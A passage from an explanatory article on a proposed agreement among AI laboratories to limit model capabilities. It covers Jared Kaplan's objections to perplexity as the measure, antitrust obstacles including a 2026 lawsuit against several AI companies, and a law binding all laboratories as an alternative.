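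A company can't reinterpret a number as easily as it can reinterpret "safe enough". Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which published the company's own perplexity figures and offered to collaborate. Kaplan objected that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. Using it as the measure would also push laboratories towards reinforcement learning, which can make a model much better at tasks without making it better at predicting text. Kaplan's objection is sound, though both laboratories have an interest in the measure's design because they compete under whatever measure they choose.

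Any agreement must also comply with antitrust law, which generally forbids competitors to agree to limit what they sell. Safety is a weak defense in American courts. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that competitive bidding would make buildings dangerous. In September 2026 chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement, the Associated Press reported. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver for safety talks, while Altman thought safety work didn't need to wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts who answered a US Chamber of Commerce question in November opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

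A law that set the same limit for all laboratories would avoid this problem, because they would be obeying a rule instead of making a deal. Each laboratory could also adopt the limit on its own, but it could later drop it, as Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause.
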